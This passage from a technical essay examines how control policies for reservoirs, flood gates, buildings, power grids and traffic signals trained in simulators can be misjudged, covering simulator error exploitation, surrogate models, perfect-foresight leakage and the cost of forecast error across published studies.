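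A policy can also keep returning to the conditions where the model is wrong. Suppose a model is exact in 99% of states and overstates the reward by 1 in the rest. The error adds an average of 0.01 per step to the score of a policy that visits all states equally, but 1 per step if the policy stays in the faulty states. The model's average accuracy does not reveal this problem, because it is measured on the states in the test data rather than those the finished policy will visit.

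### Fitting the simulator against its worst policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to take this search into account when fitting the simulator. The usual method minimises the average one-step error on the available data. They replace it with a game between two players. One chooses a policy whose score in the simulator differs as much as possible from its score on the real system. The other adjusts the simulator to make that largest difference as small as possible:

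minimise over simulators: the maximum over policies of | real score − simulated score |

A good simulator in this sense need not be realistic in every respect. Dann and colleagues give the example of a game with a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static is a poor copy of the scene, but it is perfect for the game if the static never affects the reward. For the same reason, a reservoir model could leave out surface ripples but not the spillway's capacity.

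Their main guarantee concerns many rounds of this game. In each round, one player chooses a policy and the other produces a simulator, which incurs a loss for predicting badly the transitions that the policy visits. The simulator player's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single simulator, chosen with hindsight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average score difference over all rounds is at most

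γ ÷ (1 − γ)^1.5 × √(½ × (L + regret per round))

where L is the average loss of that best simulator. Standard learning algorithms can bring the regret per round close to zero in suitable settings, and the bound then depends on L alone.

The bound is weak as a certificate for a particular installation. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 990, while the maximum score is only 100. Keeping the difference below 1 point would require L to be about 0.000002 or less. In a system with a finite number of states, L also includes the randomness of the real system, so with random inflows the bound stays above zero even for a perfect simulator. The theorem is more useful as support for the method, since it shows that success in the game limits the score differences for the policies played.

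Searching through all policies takes too much computation, so Dann and colleagues also derive a practical version. They train a policy whose reward is the simulator's one-step error, run it on the real system to collect data where the simulator is least accurate, refit the simulator and repeat. They prove that the largest score difference is at most a constant times the total error that the best such policy can collect. The proof requires a policy's score to change gradually with the state. A fixed penalty at a flood limit can violate this condition, because a millimetre of water may change the reward by the full penalty.

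The experiments support the idea within narrow limits. Dann and colleagues first tested prediction accuracy on five simulated control tasks, using initial data that under-represented difficult conditions such as collisions and joint limits. Their method reduced the error in those conditions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with an ordinary fit to that data. The average error fell in four tasks and rose in the fifth, a pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076.

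In a second test, they gave each method a million steps in the "real" environment to learn a simulator. They then trained a new policy entirely in that simulator and scored it in the real environment. The new policy came close to the best possible score in all four tasks when the simulator was learned with their method, but failed in three when it was an ordinary fit to data collected by a reward-seeking policy.

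The "real" environment in these tests was a standard benchmark simulator, not a physical system. In the second test, the final simulators came from an ordinary fit to the data that the error-seeking policy had collected, so the benefit seems to come mainly from where the method gathers data. That would limit its use for a plant or reservoir that has only its old logs. Dann and colleagues state that their approach assumes active sampling in the real environment. They suggest that reweighting a fixed dataset might work, but they did not try it.

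Few operators could allow that sampling, because a policy that looks for the fjord or lake model's worst errors would probably produce extreme water levels and use unusual gate settings. Sampling a million decisions at ten-minute intervals would also take 19 years. Dann and colleagues describe a variant that also rewards the sampling policy for doing its normal task, which keeps it closer to sensible operation but does not guarantee that it stays within a safety limit.

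Their theory also shows that, without new data, the bound on the score difference depends on how well the existing data cover the situations a policy visits. The bound grows in proportion to a coverage constant, κ, which must be large enough that no policy of interest visits any situation more than κ times as often as it occurs in the data. If a pumping policy spends 10% of its time at levels that make up 0.1% of the logs, κ is at least 100. If the logs contain no example of something the policy does, the bound is infinite.

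The method could be more practical where the "real system" is a slow simulator and the simulator to be fitted is a fast surrogate, because the error-seeking policy can then cause repeated floods without endangering a real town. This would bring the surrogate closer to the slow simulator, but would not correct the slow simulator's own errors in modelling the river.

### When the reference is another simulator

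Recent flood surrogates show how large that remaining difference can be. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial—fluvial flood forecasting* (Garofalo, Limardo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Forlì, an Italian city that flooded badly in May 2023. LISFLOOD-FP is a physics-based program that calculates how water spreads over land. The surrogate was trained on 216 of its simulations, based on 24 past events, and produces a three-day forecast in 1.7 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for LISFLOOD-FP. It is meant for flood forecasting, not control, but at that speed the 6,000 three-day episodes used for each fjord policy would take under 3 hours instead of almost 4 days.

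Garofalo and colleagues tested the surrogate on 38 events that were not used to train it. They compared its flood maps with maps that LISFLOOD-FP produced from the observed river levels and rain. They measured agreement with the critical success index (CSI), which is the area flooded in both maps divided by the area flooded in at least one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The surrogate scored 0.934 for water at least 5 centimetres deep and 0.844 for water at least 30 centimetres deep.

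They also compared LISFLOOD-FP with the official map of the area that flooded in May 2023. It scored 0.6, so 40% of the area that flooded in the model or in reality flooded in only one of them. Even this comparison was not fully independent, because that flood was one of four events they had used to calibrate the river inflows. The simulator has a grid of 100-metre cells, applies the same rainfall across the whole area and treats levees as fixed barriers, whereas part of the real flood came through levee breaches.

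The two scores allow a rough estimate of how well the surrogate would match a real flood. One minus the CSI behaves like a distance, so the distance from surrogate to reality must lie between the difference and the sum of the other two distances (surrogate to simulator and simulator to reality). If the surrogate agreed with LISFLOOD-FP at 0.934 on a flood where LISFLOOD-FP scored 0.6, the surrogate would score between 0.53 and 0.67 against the real flood. This range only illustrates the effect, because the published values come from different events and different map units. It still shows that a more accurate surrogate would barely help, since nearly all of the error comes from the simulator it imitates.

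Sallam, Coe and colleagues (2026) did similar work for the Des Plaines River near Chicago in *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model*. They trained their surrogate on simulations from a program called SynxFlow, driven by historical storms, and tested it on six storms held out of training. The best version also received a coarse simulation of each storm as an input. Its CSI was 0.839 and its average error in water depth was 4.8 centimetres, measured against SynxFlow. Sallam and colleagues describe SynxFlow as validated, but these figures don't include any error in SynxFlow itself.

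Sallam and colleagues' surrogate produces 20 slightly different forecasts for each storm, and the spread between them is meant to indicate the uncertainty. The spread was only 35 to 73% of the error. A controller that used it to set a safety margin would choose too small a margin even if SynxFlow simulated the river perfectly. Sallam and colleagues warn that the spread reflects the surrogate's own uncertainty and cannot replace varying the weather input.

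For a policy trained in a surrogate, the sim-to-real gap has two parts:

(surrogate score − simulator score) + (simulator score − real score)

The two parts of the error can have opposite signs and partly cancel. Training makes cancellation less likely because it favours policies that benefit from an error in either model. Running the finished policy in the slower simulator measures the first part and can expose a policy that exploits the surrogate. Measuring the second part requires data from the real system, or at least a comparison with a simulator that has different faults.

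## Why observed weather is not a stand-in for a forecast

Even with an exact simulator, a test score is misleading if the policy has information during the test that it won't have in operation. For a dam, a sea gate or a power grid, that information is usually the actual weather over the coming hours or days.

### What a decision may depend on

In a fair test, each decision depends only on what the controller knows when it makes that decision. De Chalendar and Glynn (2021), in *On Incorporating Forecasts into Linear State Space Model Markov Decision Processes*, state this rule for energy systems affected by weather. In words:

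action at step n = a function of (system states up to n, weather up to n, forecasts issued up to n)

*Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses the term *non-anticipativity* for the rule that a decision can depend only on information available when it is made. A perfect-foresight evaluation breaks this rule at step n by giving the policy the observed weather at steps n+1, n+2 and so on in place of forecasts.

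An evaluator can test whether a policy uses future weather by changing the recorded weather after step n, keeping the measurements and issued forecasts up to step n the same, and running the policy again. If the action at step n changes, the policy was using weather data that would not have been available at that step.

The check should cover a policy's training as well as its inputs. A policy that receives only current readings can still fail the check if it was trained on the same days it is scored on, as the fjord policies were.

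### Four ways to train and test

Studies of weather-driven control combine observed weather and forecasts in four main ways, which support different conclusions:

| Training | Test or service | What the score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Observed weather | Issued forecasts | What happens when a policy treats forecasts as exact |
| Observed weather | Observed weather | Whether the policy can run the system when it knows the future |
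| Observed weather plus artificial noise | Observed weather, with or without noise | Whether the policy tolerates errors like those added |
| Issued forecasts | Issued forecasts from other years | Expected performance with that forecasting system, apart from errors in the environment model |

A policy trained on observed weather will run on forecasts once an operator installs it. A published score based on observed weather doesn't show how the policy responds to a wrong forecast, so the operator would first find that out in use. Scoring the same policy twice on the same events, once with observed weather and once with the forecasts issued at the time, measures how much forecast error lowers its score.

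### Perfect foresight as a bound

Perfect foresight has a legitimate use, which is to calculate a limit on what any policy could achieve. Take one past sequence of weather and let a computer find the cheapest plan with the whole sequence known. No policy can do better on that sequence, because the computer could have chosen the same actions. Averaging over many sequences gives

average of (lowest possible cost on each sequence) ≤ lowest average cost of any policy that obeys the rule

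*Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) credits the general form of this result to Brown, Smith and Sun (2010). The plan behind the left-hand side may depend on the entire future, as *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) notes, so its value is not the score of a usable policy. But if a reservoir policy has an average cost of 110 and this bound is 100, better forecasts and better learning together can reduce the cost by at most about 9%. Similarly, if the best plan made with hindsight still floods the town, the flood is not due to a flaw in the policy.

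The bound can be very loose. Suppose an operator must match tomorrow's release to tomorrow's inflow, which varies around its average with a standard deviation of 20, and the loss is the square of the mismatch. With perfect foresight the loss is 0. Without any forecast, the best choice is to release the average, and the expected loss is 20² = 400.

Brown, Smith and Sun correct for this by penalising the optimiser for using future information. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017), any penalty is valid if, on average, it does not penalise a policy that does not use future information. In the release example, the ideal penalty is the expected loss of the chosen release minus its actual loss on the day. Adding it to the actual loss leaves only the expected loss, 400 + a², where a is the distance between the release and the average inflow.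 The optimiser minimises this by choosing a = 0, which raises the bound from 0 to 400, the true best value. In a real problem, the ideal penalty depends on future losses that nobody knows exactly, so researchers build it from estimates.

These bounds also require the optimiser to find the best plan for the whole period, using the same model that scores the policy. In *Gym-ANM*, a set of test problems for electricity networks, Henry and Ernst (2021) compared learned policies with a controller that did not meet this requirement. It received perfect forecasts of demand and generation but planned with simplified, linear grid equations. Planning 32 steps (eight hours) ahead, it scored −29.1 with no safety margin and −14.7 with one, where zero is the best possible score. The margin is an extra restriction, which can never improve the result of an exact optimisation, so it probably helped by compensating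 for errors in the simplified equations.

With a horizon of only two hours, the same controller scored −99.7 at best. Two learned policies without forecasts beat it, averaging −56.1 and −93.6. These policies could also anticipate demand and generation to some extent, because the test repeats the same 24 hours of both every day and includes the time in the policy's input. Henry and Ernst describe the perfect-forecast score as a loose lower bound on the best achievable performance, so a good policy should be able to reach it. A reader who took it for an upper limit would misjudge how much a policy could still improve.

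### How foresight removes the safety margin

An operator might drain a basin before each storm because the outlet cannot discharge during it. The policy drains just enough for the predicted water level to peak m centimetres below the limit, where m is the safety margin and may be zero. The basin overflows if the water peaks more than m centimetres above the prediction. If forecast errors in the peak level are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the probability of overflow is 1 − Φ(m/10), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

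| Margin (cm) | Overflows with perfect foresight | Overflows with real forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 48% |
| 16.4 | 0% | 5% |
| 23.3 | 0% | 1% |

All four policies have a perfect safety record when tested on observed weather, so that test cannot help an operator choose between them. The failure rates are per storm. With ten independent storms a year, a 5% failure rate means a 40% chance of at least one overflow in the year, and a 1% rate means about a 10% chance.

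Training on observed weather makes matters worse, because a margin usually has drawbacks, such as lost water or extra gate movements, and brings no benefit when the future is known. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each centimetre of margin and 1,000 for an overflow. The best margin is zero with perfect foresight. With errors spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 centimetres, the range of sea-level noise in the fjord study's training, the best margin is 0.5 centimetres, since a larger one prevents no further overflows. Against the real errors in this example, the best margin is about 27 centimetres, with an average total penalty of about 30 per storm, compared with about 480 for the policy with the half-centimetre margin.

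The example applies only where the policy cannot release water during the storm, as at the fjord during a high sea.

### How far to trust a forecast

Forecast error also affects efficiency when no safety limit is involved. Return to the operator who tries to match tomorrow's inflow, and add a forecast equal to the true inflow plus an independent error. The operator can trust the forecast completely, ignore it and release the average, or shrink it towards the average:

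release = average + w × (forecast − average), with w = 20² ÷ (20² + error²)

Here "error" is the standard deviation of the forecast error. This value of w gives the lowest expected squared loss of any fixed weight.

| Forecast error | Best weight w | Loss if trusted | Loss if shrunk | Loss if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 900 | 277 | 400 |

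A policy trained on observed weather learns a weight of 1, as in the top row, and a test on observed weather would rank that policy first. But if the real forecasts have an error of 10, it loses 25% more than necessary. If the error is 30, it does more than twice as badly as a policy with no forecast, even though the forecast still contains useful information.

How much the operator should shrink a forecast depends on how the provider prepares it. De Chalendar and Glynn define a forecast as the *conditional expectation* of the weather, the average of all outcomes consistent with what the forecaster knows. Such a forecast is already shrunk and therefore varies less than the weather itself, so for squared losses the operator should use it unchanged.

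Some providers increase the variation in their forecasts. Klein, Crockett and Dunn (1965), in *Objective Prediction of Daily Surface Temperature*, multiplied one of their temperature equations by 1.28 so that its forecasts would vary about as much as the observed temperatures, because most users preferred forecasts that predicted more of the extremes. The factor is the reciprocal of a correlation of 0.78. At that correlation, this "inflation" raises the expected squared error by about 12%. A controller that uses such a forecast needs to undo the inflation, and it cannot learn to do so from observed weather.

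### Forecasts as part of the state

One way to teach a policy how useful forecasts are is to include them in the state. De Chalendar and Glynn work this out for weather that follows linear equations. Their key condition is that revisions to the forecast for a fixed day must average zero, given what the forecaster knew before. If Monday's forecast for Friday is the best estimate available, nobody on Monday can tell whether Tuesday's forecast will be higher or lower. In a simulation that violates this condition, the policy could exploit patterns during training that it would not find in service.

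They describe two main versions. With a *static* forecast, the controller uses only the forecasts available at the start, and the model includes their remaining uncertainty. The fjord study's method resembles this but removes almost all of the uncertainty. With a *dynamic* forecast, the controller receives a new set of forecasts at every step, and the state contains the forecasts for the next r steps. A policy trained this way can learn to postpone a costly action until the next forecast. A policy trained with perfect foresight would never learn the value of waiting, because later forecasts would contain nothing new.

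The dynamic version becomes hard to compute as r grows. Forecasts of sea level and wind at ten-minute intervals for three days would add 864 numbers to the fjord policy's state.

A common compromise is *model predictive control*, which calculates a plan from the current forecasts, carries out the first action and recalculates when new forecasts arrive. De Chalendar and Glynn point out that the controller calculates each plan, including how much to do now, without allowing for the better forecasts that will arrive later.

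### Perfect prognosis and model output statistics

Meteorologists faced the same problem in the 1940s. They could predict large-scale pressure patterns a few days ahead, but people wanted to know about local rain and temperature. One solution was to fit a statistical relationship between pressure patterns and local weather observed at about the same time, then apply it to predicted patterns. This became known as *perfect prognosis*, or "perfect prog", because it treats the prediction as if it were perfect, as the American Meteorological Society's *Perfect prognostic* explains.

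In 1948, William Klein tested a method for estimating five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley from pressure maps. *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), a history by one of the field's pioneers, reports that with observed maps from periods not used in the fitting, the method put the rainfall in the right class about two-thirds of the time and clearly beat an official forecaster. With only the input changed, to maps that forecasters had predicted, it was right about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecaster. Someone who evaluated the method on observed maps alone would have recommended it for daily use.

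Klein concluded that the method would become valuable once the predicted maps improved, and his later work partly supports this. In a 1965 report, Klein and colleagues found that the correlation between three-day temperature forecasts and observations rose from 0.40 in the first year to 0.50 in each of the next two, while a control forecast hardly improved. They thought the probable reason was a better numerical weather model, introduced in June 1962.

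In the mid-1960s, Glahn wanted to fit the relationships to the weather model's own forecasts. This required a long series of forecasts from one model, but the operational models were changing too fast to provide it, so his group built its own small model to produce the data. In June 1968 the group issued its first forecasts fitted this way, for surface wind at 105 stations in the eastern United States. It had only a few months of data, so it had to pool all the stations to get a usable sample.

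The method became known as *model output statistics* (MOS). Glahn and Dale Lowry defined it in 1972, in a passage quoted in NOAA's *What is MOS?*, as relating the quantity to be predicted to "variables forecast by a numerical model at some projection time(s)". Klein and Glahn (1974) explain in *Forecasting Local Weather by Means of Model Output Statistics* that this builds the model's bias and inaccuracy into the equations. In the inflow example, a least-squares fit to past forecasts would produce the weights of 0.80 and 0.31. Extensive testing showed that MOS was better than perfect prognosis, according to *The Early Years*, an account of Glahn's career. Klein, who had championed perfect prognosis for two decades, became a strong supporter of MOS.

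Training a policy on observed weather and running it on forecasts corresponds to perfect prognosis, while training it on issued forecasts corresponds to model output statistics (MOS). Perfect prognosis, the older method, has one advantage over MOS in that its equations can benefit from a better weather model without being refitted. According to NOAA, MOS needs a long sample, does not account for unusual climatic conditions, and needs new equations fitted to new data when the weather model changes. A policy trained on issued forecasts has the same limitations. Hindcasts and synthetic forecasts can lengthen the record if their errors resemble those of the forecasts the policy will receive.

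Using observed weather was also less of a problem for perfect prognosis than it is for a control policy. Klein's equations described how rain depends on pressure, and that relationship holds even when the forecast is wrong. A policy trained with observed weather as its forecast learns how much to drain when the coming level is certain, which is the wrong amount when the level is uncertain.

### Why small random noise does not solve the problem

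Observed weather with random errors added can substitute for real forecasts only if the errors have a realistic size and structure. A realistic size is easier to choose, but independent noise of constant size lacks a realistic structure.

Forecast errors grow with lead time. The temperature forecasts in Klein and colleagues' report correlated with observations at 0.64 one day ahead and 0.53 two days ahead. Modern forecasts are much better, but they still get worse with lead time. A policy trained with the same noise at every lead time learns to rely on the third day's forecast as much as the first's, and may commit to an action too early.

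They also persist. In de Chalendar and Glynn's model, the errors in a set of forecasts issued together follow

error at the next step = g × error at this step + new error

where g is the share of an unusual weather condition that carries over from one step to the next. As an illustration, let g be 0.9 and let the standard deviation of the information that forecasters gain about a given step halve with each extra step ahead. If the error one step ahead has a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.44 two steps ahead and 1.73 three steps ahead, and the errors at the first two steps have a correlation of 0.63. These figures follow from the model and are not measurements.

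The persistence of forecast errors matters because a basin accumulates flow over many hours. If the sea-level forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a simulation draws a new error every ten minutes, the average error over three days, or 432 steps, has a standard deviation of only about half a centimetre. If each error lasts six hours, the standard deviation of the average is 2.9 centimetres, and if one error lasts all three days, it is 10 centimetres. A simulation whose errors are the right size but too short-lived can therefore make a policy look much safer than it is.

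Forecast errors in different variables tend to occur together. If a storm is stronger than forecast, the wind, the rain and the sea level may all exceed their forecasts on the same day. Suppose a gate can handle an unexpectedly high sea or unexpectedly heavy rain, but not both, and each has a 5% chance of occurring in a given event. A simulation that draws the two errors independently produces both in 0.25% of events, but if they always occur together, the true figure is 5%, which is 20 times as high.

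Forecast errors are often largest in extreme events, even when the forecast is as good as the available information allows. Suppose water levels have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the forecast is a conditional expectation, and its error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Among events that reach 60 centimetres above average, the forecast is too low by 15 centimetres on average. The margin of 16.4 centimetres, which is too small in 5% of all events, is too small in about 44% of these. The 2002 sea-level forecasts for Hvide Sande were also furthest below the observed levels when the water was highest that year. Adding zero-mean noise to the observed level does not reproduce this shortfall.

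### Memorising a single record

A policy can exploit the future even if it receives no forecast. Training usually replays the same few years many times, and the recent weather may be enough to identify the date. If 40 millimetres of rain followed by two dry days occurs only once in the record, a flexible policy can learn what came next. Its training score then benefits from knowledge of the future, even though its inputs satisfy the non-anticipation rule. Scoring the policy on years left out of training reveals the problem.

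In an early example, *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the Bansagar Dam in central India on data from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. The policies received the reservoir level and the rainfall of previous days, but no forecast. The researchers built four simulators, three with statistical models of the inflow and one that used the real data directly, and trained policies in each with three learning algorithms.

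One of these algorithms, DDPG, scored higher in training than a more stable relative, TD3. But the DDPG policy trained on the real data did poorly when tested on the real data for 2019, and TD3 did better. Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting to the training record as one possible reason, and they take the result as a sign that simulators need to model the rainfall instead of replaying the real data.

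The evidence for that explanation is weak. Wang and colleagues used only one test year and tested the best of five training runs for each policy. TD3 learned from the same seven years without the same loss, so DDPG's instability could also explain the result. Training on newly generated rainfall sequences would make memorising harder, but the policy would then depend on how well those sequences represent rare floods.

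## How much forecast error costs: results from reservoirs, buildings, grids and traffic

Studies of a reservoir, air conditioning, power restoration and traffic lights have compared how controllers perform when given realistic forecasts and when given the observed future, or something close to it. The losses from forecast error ranged from some water to more than a third of a controller's score. In the traffic study, even a perfect forecast brought no clear benefit.

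### Lake Mendocino: a cost in stored water

The longest of these tests covers 26 years at Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California. Engineers designed the release rule being tested, so it isn't a learned policy, but evaluating it raises the same problem. The US Army Corps of Engineers operates the lake for flood control, and Sonoma Water, a local agency, operates it for water supply. Under the existing rules, a guide curve sets the maximum water-supply storage for each day of the year, and operators release water above it even when no storm is coming.

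Delaney, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir*, tested an alternative that uses an ensemble of 61 possible inflow sequences for the next 15 days. Each day the rule works as follows:

1. It simulates the lake's storage under each sequence, assuming no flood release.
2. For each of the coming days, it counts the share of sequences in which storage exceeds 111,000 acre-feet (137 million cubic metres).
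3. If that share is above a tolerated level, it calculates releases that bring the share back down.

Flood releases may not add to river flows above 8,000 cubic feet per second (227 cubic metres per second) at Hopland, the most flood-prone area downstream.

The California-Nevada River Forecast Center produced hindcasts for 1985 to 2010 with about the same skill as its operational forecasts at the time of the study. A conference poster by Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, compares three simulations of those years: one that follows the existing rules, one that applies the ensemble rule to the hindcasts, and one that applies the ensemble rule to the observed flows.

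| Simulation | Stored water | Flows above flood stage at Hopland |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Lowest | Reference case |
| Ensemble rule with hindcasts | Median 33% higher on 10 May and 36% higher at the end of September | No increase |
| Ensemble rule with observed flows | Highest | No increase |

The 33% figure, from the 2020 paper, is for the end of the flood season. The 36% figure, from the poster, amounts to about 20,000 acre-feet (25 million cubic metres). The ensemble rule increased storage at the end of September in all but six of the wettest years.

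The flood of February 1986, the largest in the simulated period, shows how the rule works. While the forecasts were dry, it let the lake rise above the guide curve. The forecast of 8 February was wet, so the rule began seven days of releases. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations, Lake Mendocino Demonstration Project* (Delaney and Mendoza, 2016) gives the release for that day as 1,936 cubic feet per second (55 cubic metres per second). By the time the storm arrived, the lake was below the guide curve. Both this rule and the existing rules then cut releases to a minimum while the river was in flood. Under the existing rules, the lake rose above the emergency spillway, which prolonged minor flooding downstream.

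In these simulations, forecast error reduced the amount of stored water but did not cause more flooding. With perfect foresight, the rule releases only as much water as necessary, while with an ensemble of 61 possible flow sequences it also releases water for storms that may not arrive. The spread of the ensemble therefore provides a safety margin but leaves less water in storage than perfect foresight would.

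The flood result is less certain than the storage result. The simulation covers 26 years, a short period for judging rare floods, and excludes the largest flood on record at Lake Mendocino. The model uses daily steps, although operators usually decide more often, and it covers only the upper river. According to the poster, the releases may increase flood risk further downstream. Delaney and Mendoza recommend adding synthetic floods and shortening the time step.

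### Cooling a building with a real forecast

At Lake Mendocino, most of the benefit over the existing rules seems to have come from using forecasts at all, but a controller can also lose most of its benefit when it has to use real forecasts. *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control of Air-Conditioning Systems with Delayed Activation* (Bayer, Tempone and Wilkosz, 2026) studies an industrial air-conditioning system that takes an hour to warm up. During that hour it uses energy but doesn't cool the building, so the controller has to switch it on before the building needs cooling.

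Every six hours the controller receives a new weather forecast and simulates 8,000 ways the actual weather might differ from it. It then calculates a policy for the next 12 hours and follows it for the first six. Bayer and colleagues fitted the model of forecast errors to data from 2021 to 2023 and tested the controller on forecasts and observed weather for Berlin in 2024. The costs in the model include running the system, switching it on or off, and failing to provide cooling or drying when the weather makes it necessary.

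| Controller | Average cost per day | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | $480 | – |
| Policy with operational forecasts | $478 | 0.41% |
| Policy with forecasts built from observed weather | $464 | 3.33% |

For the last row, Bayer and colleagues averaged the observed weather over time windows and gave the controller the averages as forecasts. These "synthetic forecasts", as they call them, do not imitate the errors of a forecasting system. A window can include hours after the decision, so the controller may receive information that nobody had at the time. The saving was eight times as large as the saving with operational forecasts.

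Bayer and colleagues caution that the experiment does not prove forecast error is the main limitation, because it does not separate forecast error from errors due to the regression used to calculate the policy, the time steps, the short planning window and the weather model. Yet in their conclusion they suggest that forecast accuracy limits performance more than the control method does. The caution is easier to defend, since the stronger claim rests on one comparison in one city.

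Both savings also depend on the test case. Berlin's weather in 2024 was rarely within the chosen comfort range, so leaving the system on was nearly the right decision. The study uses outdoor temperature and humidity in place of indoor conditions, and its cost figures are illustrative, so the savings are not measurements of a building's energy use.

Other research on building control still reports its main results with exact forecasts. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) simulates a Tokyo office where a heat pump cools water in a storage tank. The controller sets the heat pump to one of four output levels each hour, aiming to use electricity when its carbon intensity is low without running short of cooling. The main test covers three days and gives the controllers exact forecasts of each day's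 cooling demand and carbon intensity.

Under those conditions, model predictive control, which replans every hour, scored 60.9 kilograms of CO₂, compared with the optimum of 60.8. Shioda and colleagues also trained an existing language model, gpt-oss-20b, to make the decisions, which reduced its score from 70.5 to 61.2. During training, they scored each possible action with a calculation that used exact future demand.

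They then repeated the test with demand forecasts that were about 5 to 12% too low during working hours. Model predictive control, which was almost perfect in the main test, was the only controller that failed to meet the cooling demand. Its plan followed the forecast so closely that too little stored cooling remained when demand was higher than predicted.

The trained language model met the demand, but its written reasoning treated the forecast as exact, even though the prompt warned that the forecast might be wrong and included statistics on recent errors. Shioda and colleagues do not regard this as robust control. They say the model ignored the warning because training never rewarded it for allowing for uncertainty, and they suggest scoring actions against many possible demand sequences instead. GPT-5, a larger model that they had not trained for the task, did use the warning, at one point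 choosing a medium output to keep some cooling in reserve.

The comparison was not entirely even, because model predictive control received the biased forecast without the warning or the error statistics. A planner that corrected its forecast for recent bias might also have met the demand. The test also used only one pattern of errors, all in the same direction, so we can't estimate any controller's failure rate from it.

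### When learned policies overtake planners

Two studies of power restoration systematically varied the size of the forecast error. In both, a storm or other failure has cut a local grid off from the main network. The controller has a battery, a generator with limited fuel, solar panels and a wind turbine, and it must restore power to the most important users first. It makes 72 decisions, one every five minutes for six hours.

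The main difficulty in the first study, *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022), was a penalty for cutting off a user whose power had already been restored. The penalty equalled the reward for supplying that user for 100 steps, which is longer than a whole episode. A controller that restored power because of an overoptimistic wind forecast and later had to cut the user off would therefore lose more than it had gained.

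Zhang and colleagues had no archive of issued forecasts, so they added errors to the observed solar and wind generation. At an error level of 10%, the forecast for six hours ahead is wrong by an average of 10% of the generator's capacity, before forecasts are restricted to physically possible values. The errors accumulate with lead time. After each step, the latest measurement corrects the forecast, mainly for the next two hours. The structure of these errors is closer to that of real forecast errors than independent noise at every step would be, but nobody checked them against a forecasting system at the site.

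The study compared learned policies with two model predictive control planners, one of which kept some generation in reserve, on 504 scenarios at each level of forecast error. With exact forecasts, the planner without a reserve scored 27.6, while learned policies scored 25.2 with a one-hour look-ahead and 26.9 with six hours. The planners also did better at 5% error, but the learned policies did better at higher levels because the planners restored power to users and later had to cut it off again.

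Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policies having learned in training that the forecasts were unreliable. The training results offer some support. Training began with exact forecasts and a simpler version of the task, then switched to forecasts with errors and the full task. Rewards fell at the switch, and they fell further when the forecast error was higher. With more training, the average reward at an error level of 25% recovered to 22.7, close to the 23.3 reached with exact forecasts. The policies trained with exact forecasts had come to depend on them, and training with the errors removed most of the loss.

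ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, repeated the comparison in a similar simulated grid. The table gives their restoration rewards, with higher numbers better, for model predictive control and for policies with different look-ahead periods. The policies learned through an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score well.

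| Forecast error | Planner | Learned, 1 hour ahead | Learned, 2 hours ahead | Learned, 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.98 | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.94 |
| 5% | 18.63 | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.56 |
| 10% | 17.28 | 16.63 | 18.29 | 15.81 |
| 15% | 15.10 | 18.63 | 17.58 | 15.79 |
| 20% | 14.57 | 18.48 | 17.96 | 15.19 |
| 25% | 12.86 | 16.70 | 16.64 | 14.07 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the planner loses 36% of its reward, the policy with a one-hour look-ahead loses 8%, and the one with a six-hour look-ahead loses 26%. The planner and the learned policies are practically tied at 5% error, but all the learned policies in the table beat the planner at 15% and above.

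A longer look-ahead helped in the 2022 study when forecasts were accurate. It hurt in both studies when they were poor, partly because forecasts several hours ahead contain less useful information when errors are large. Zhang and colleagues add that the longer input makes training harder. This would explain why the policies with more information did worse, even though a perfectly trained policy could in principle ignore the hours that don't help.

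Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The one-hour policy scored 16.63 at an error level of 10% and 18.63 at 15%, an improvement that larger forecast errors can't explain. Each error level had a separately trained policy, so a difference of two points may be due to chance in training. The planner's loss of seven points is much clearer.

Learned policies did not always perform well either. In the same comparison by ul Abdeen and colleagues, the widely used algorithm PPO had a negative reward at every error level, even with exact forecasts. Another algorithm, DDPG, scored between 6 and 11, always well below the planner.

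The learned policies had two other advantages. The first was that, in both studies, researchers trained and tested a separate policy at each error level. An operator whose forecasts turned out worse than those used in training could not expect the same protection against forecast error. The second advantage was that the planners used only a single forecast. A planner that accounted for many possible futures, as the Lake Mendocino rule does, would have been a stronger baseline.

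### Exact arrivals and longer queues

Even accurate forecasts may not help. In *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested controllers for nine sets of traffic lights in Xuancheng, China. They reconstructed demand from 29 days of traffic records and reserved seven days for the final test, which simulated traffic from 7 to 8 a.m.

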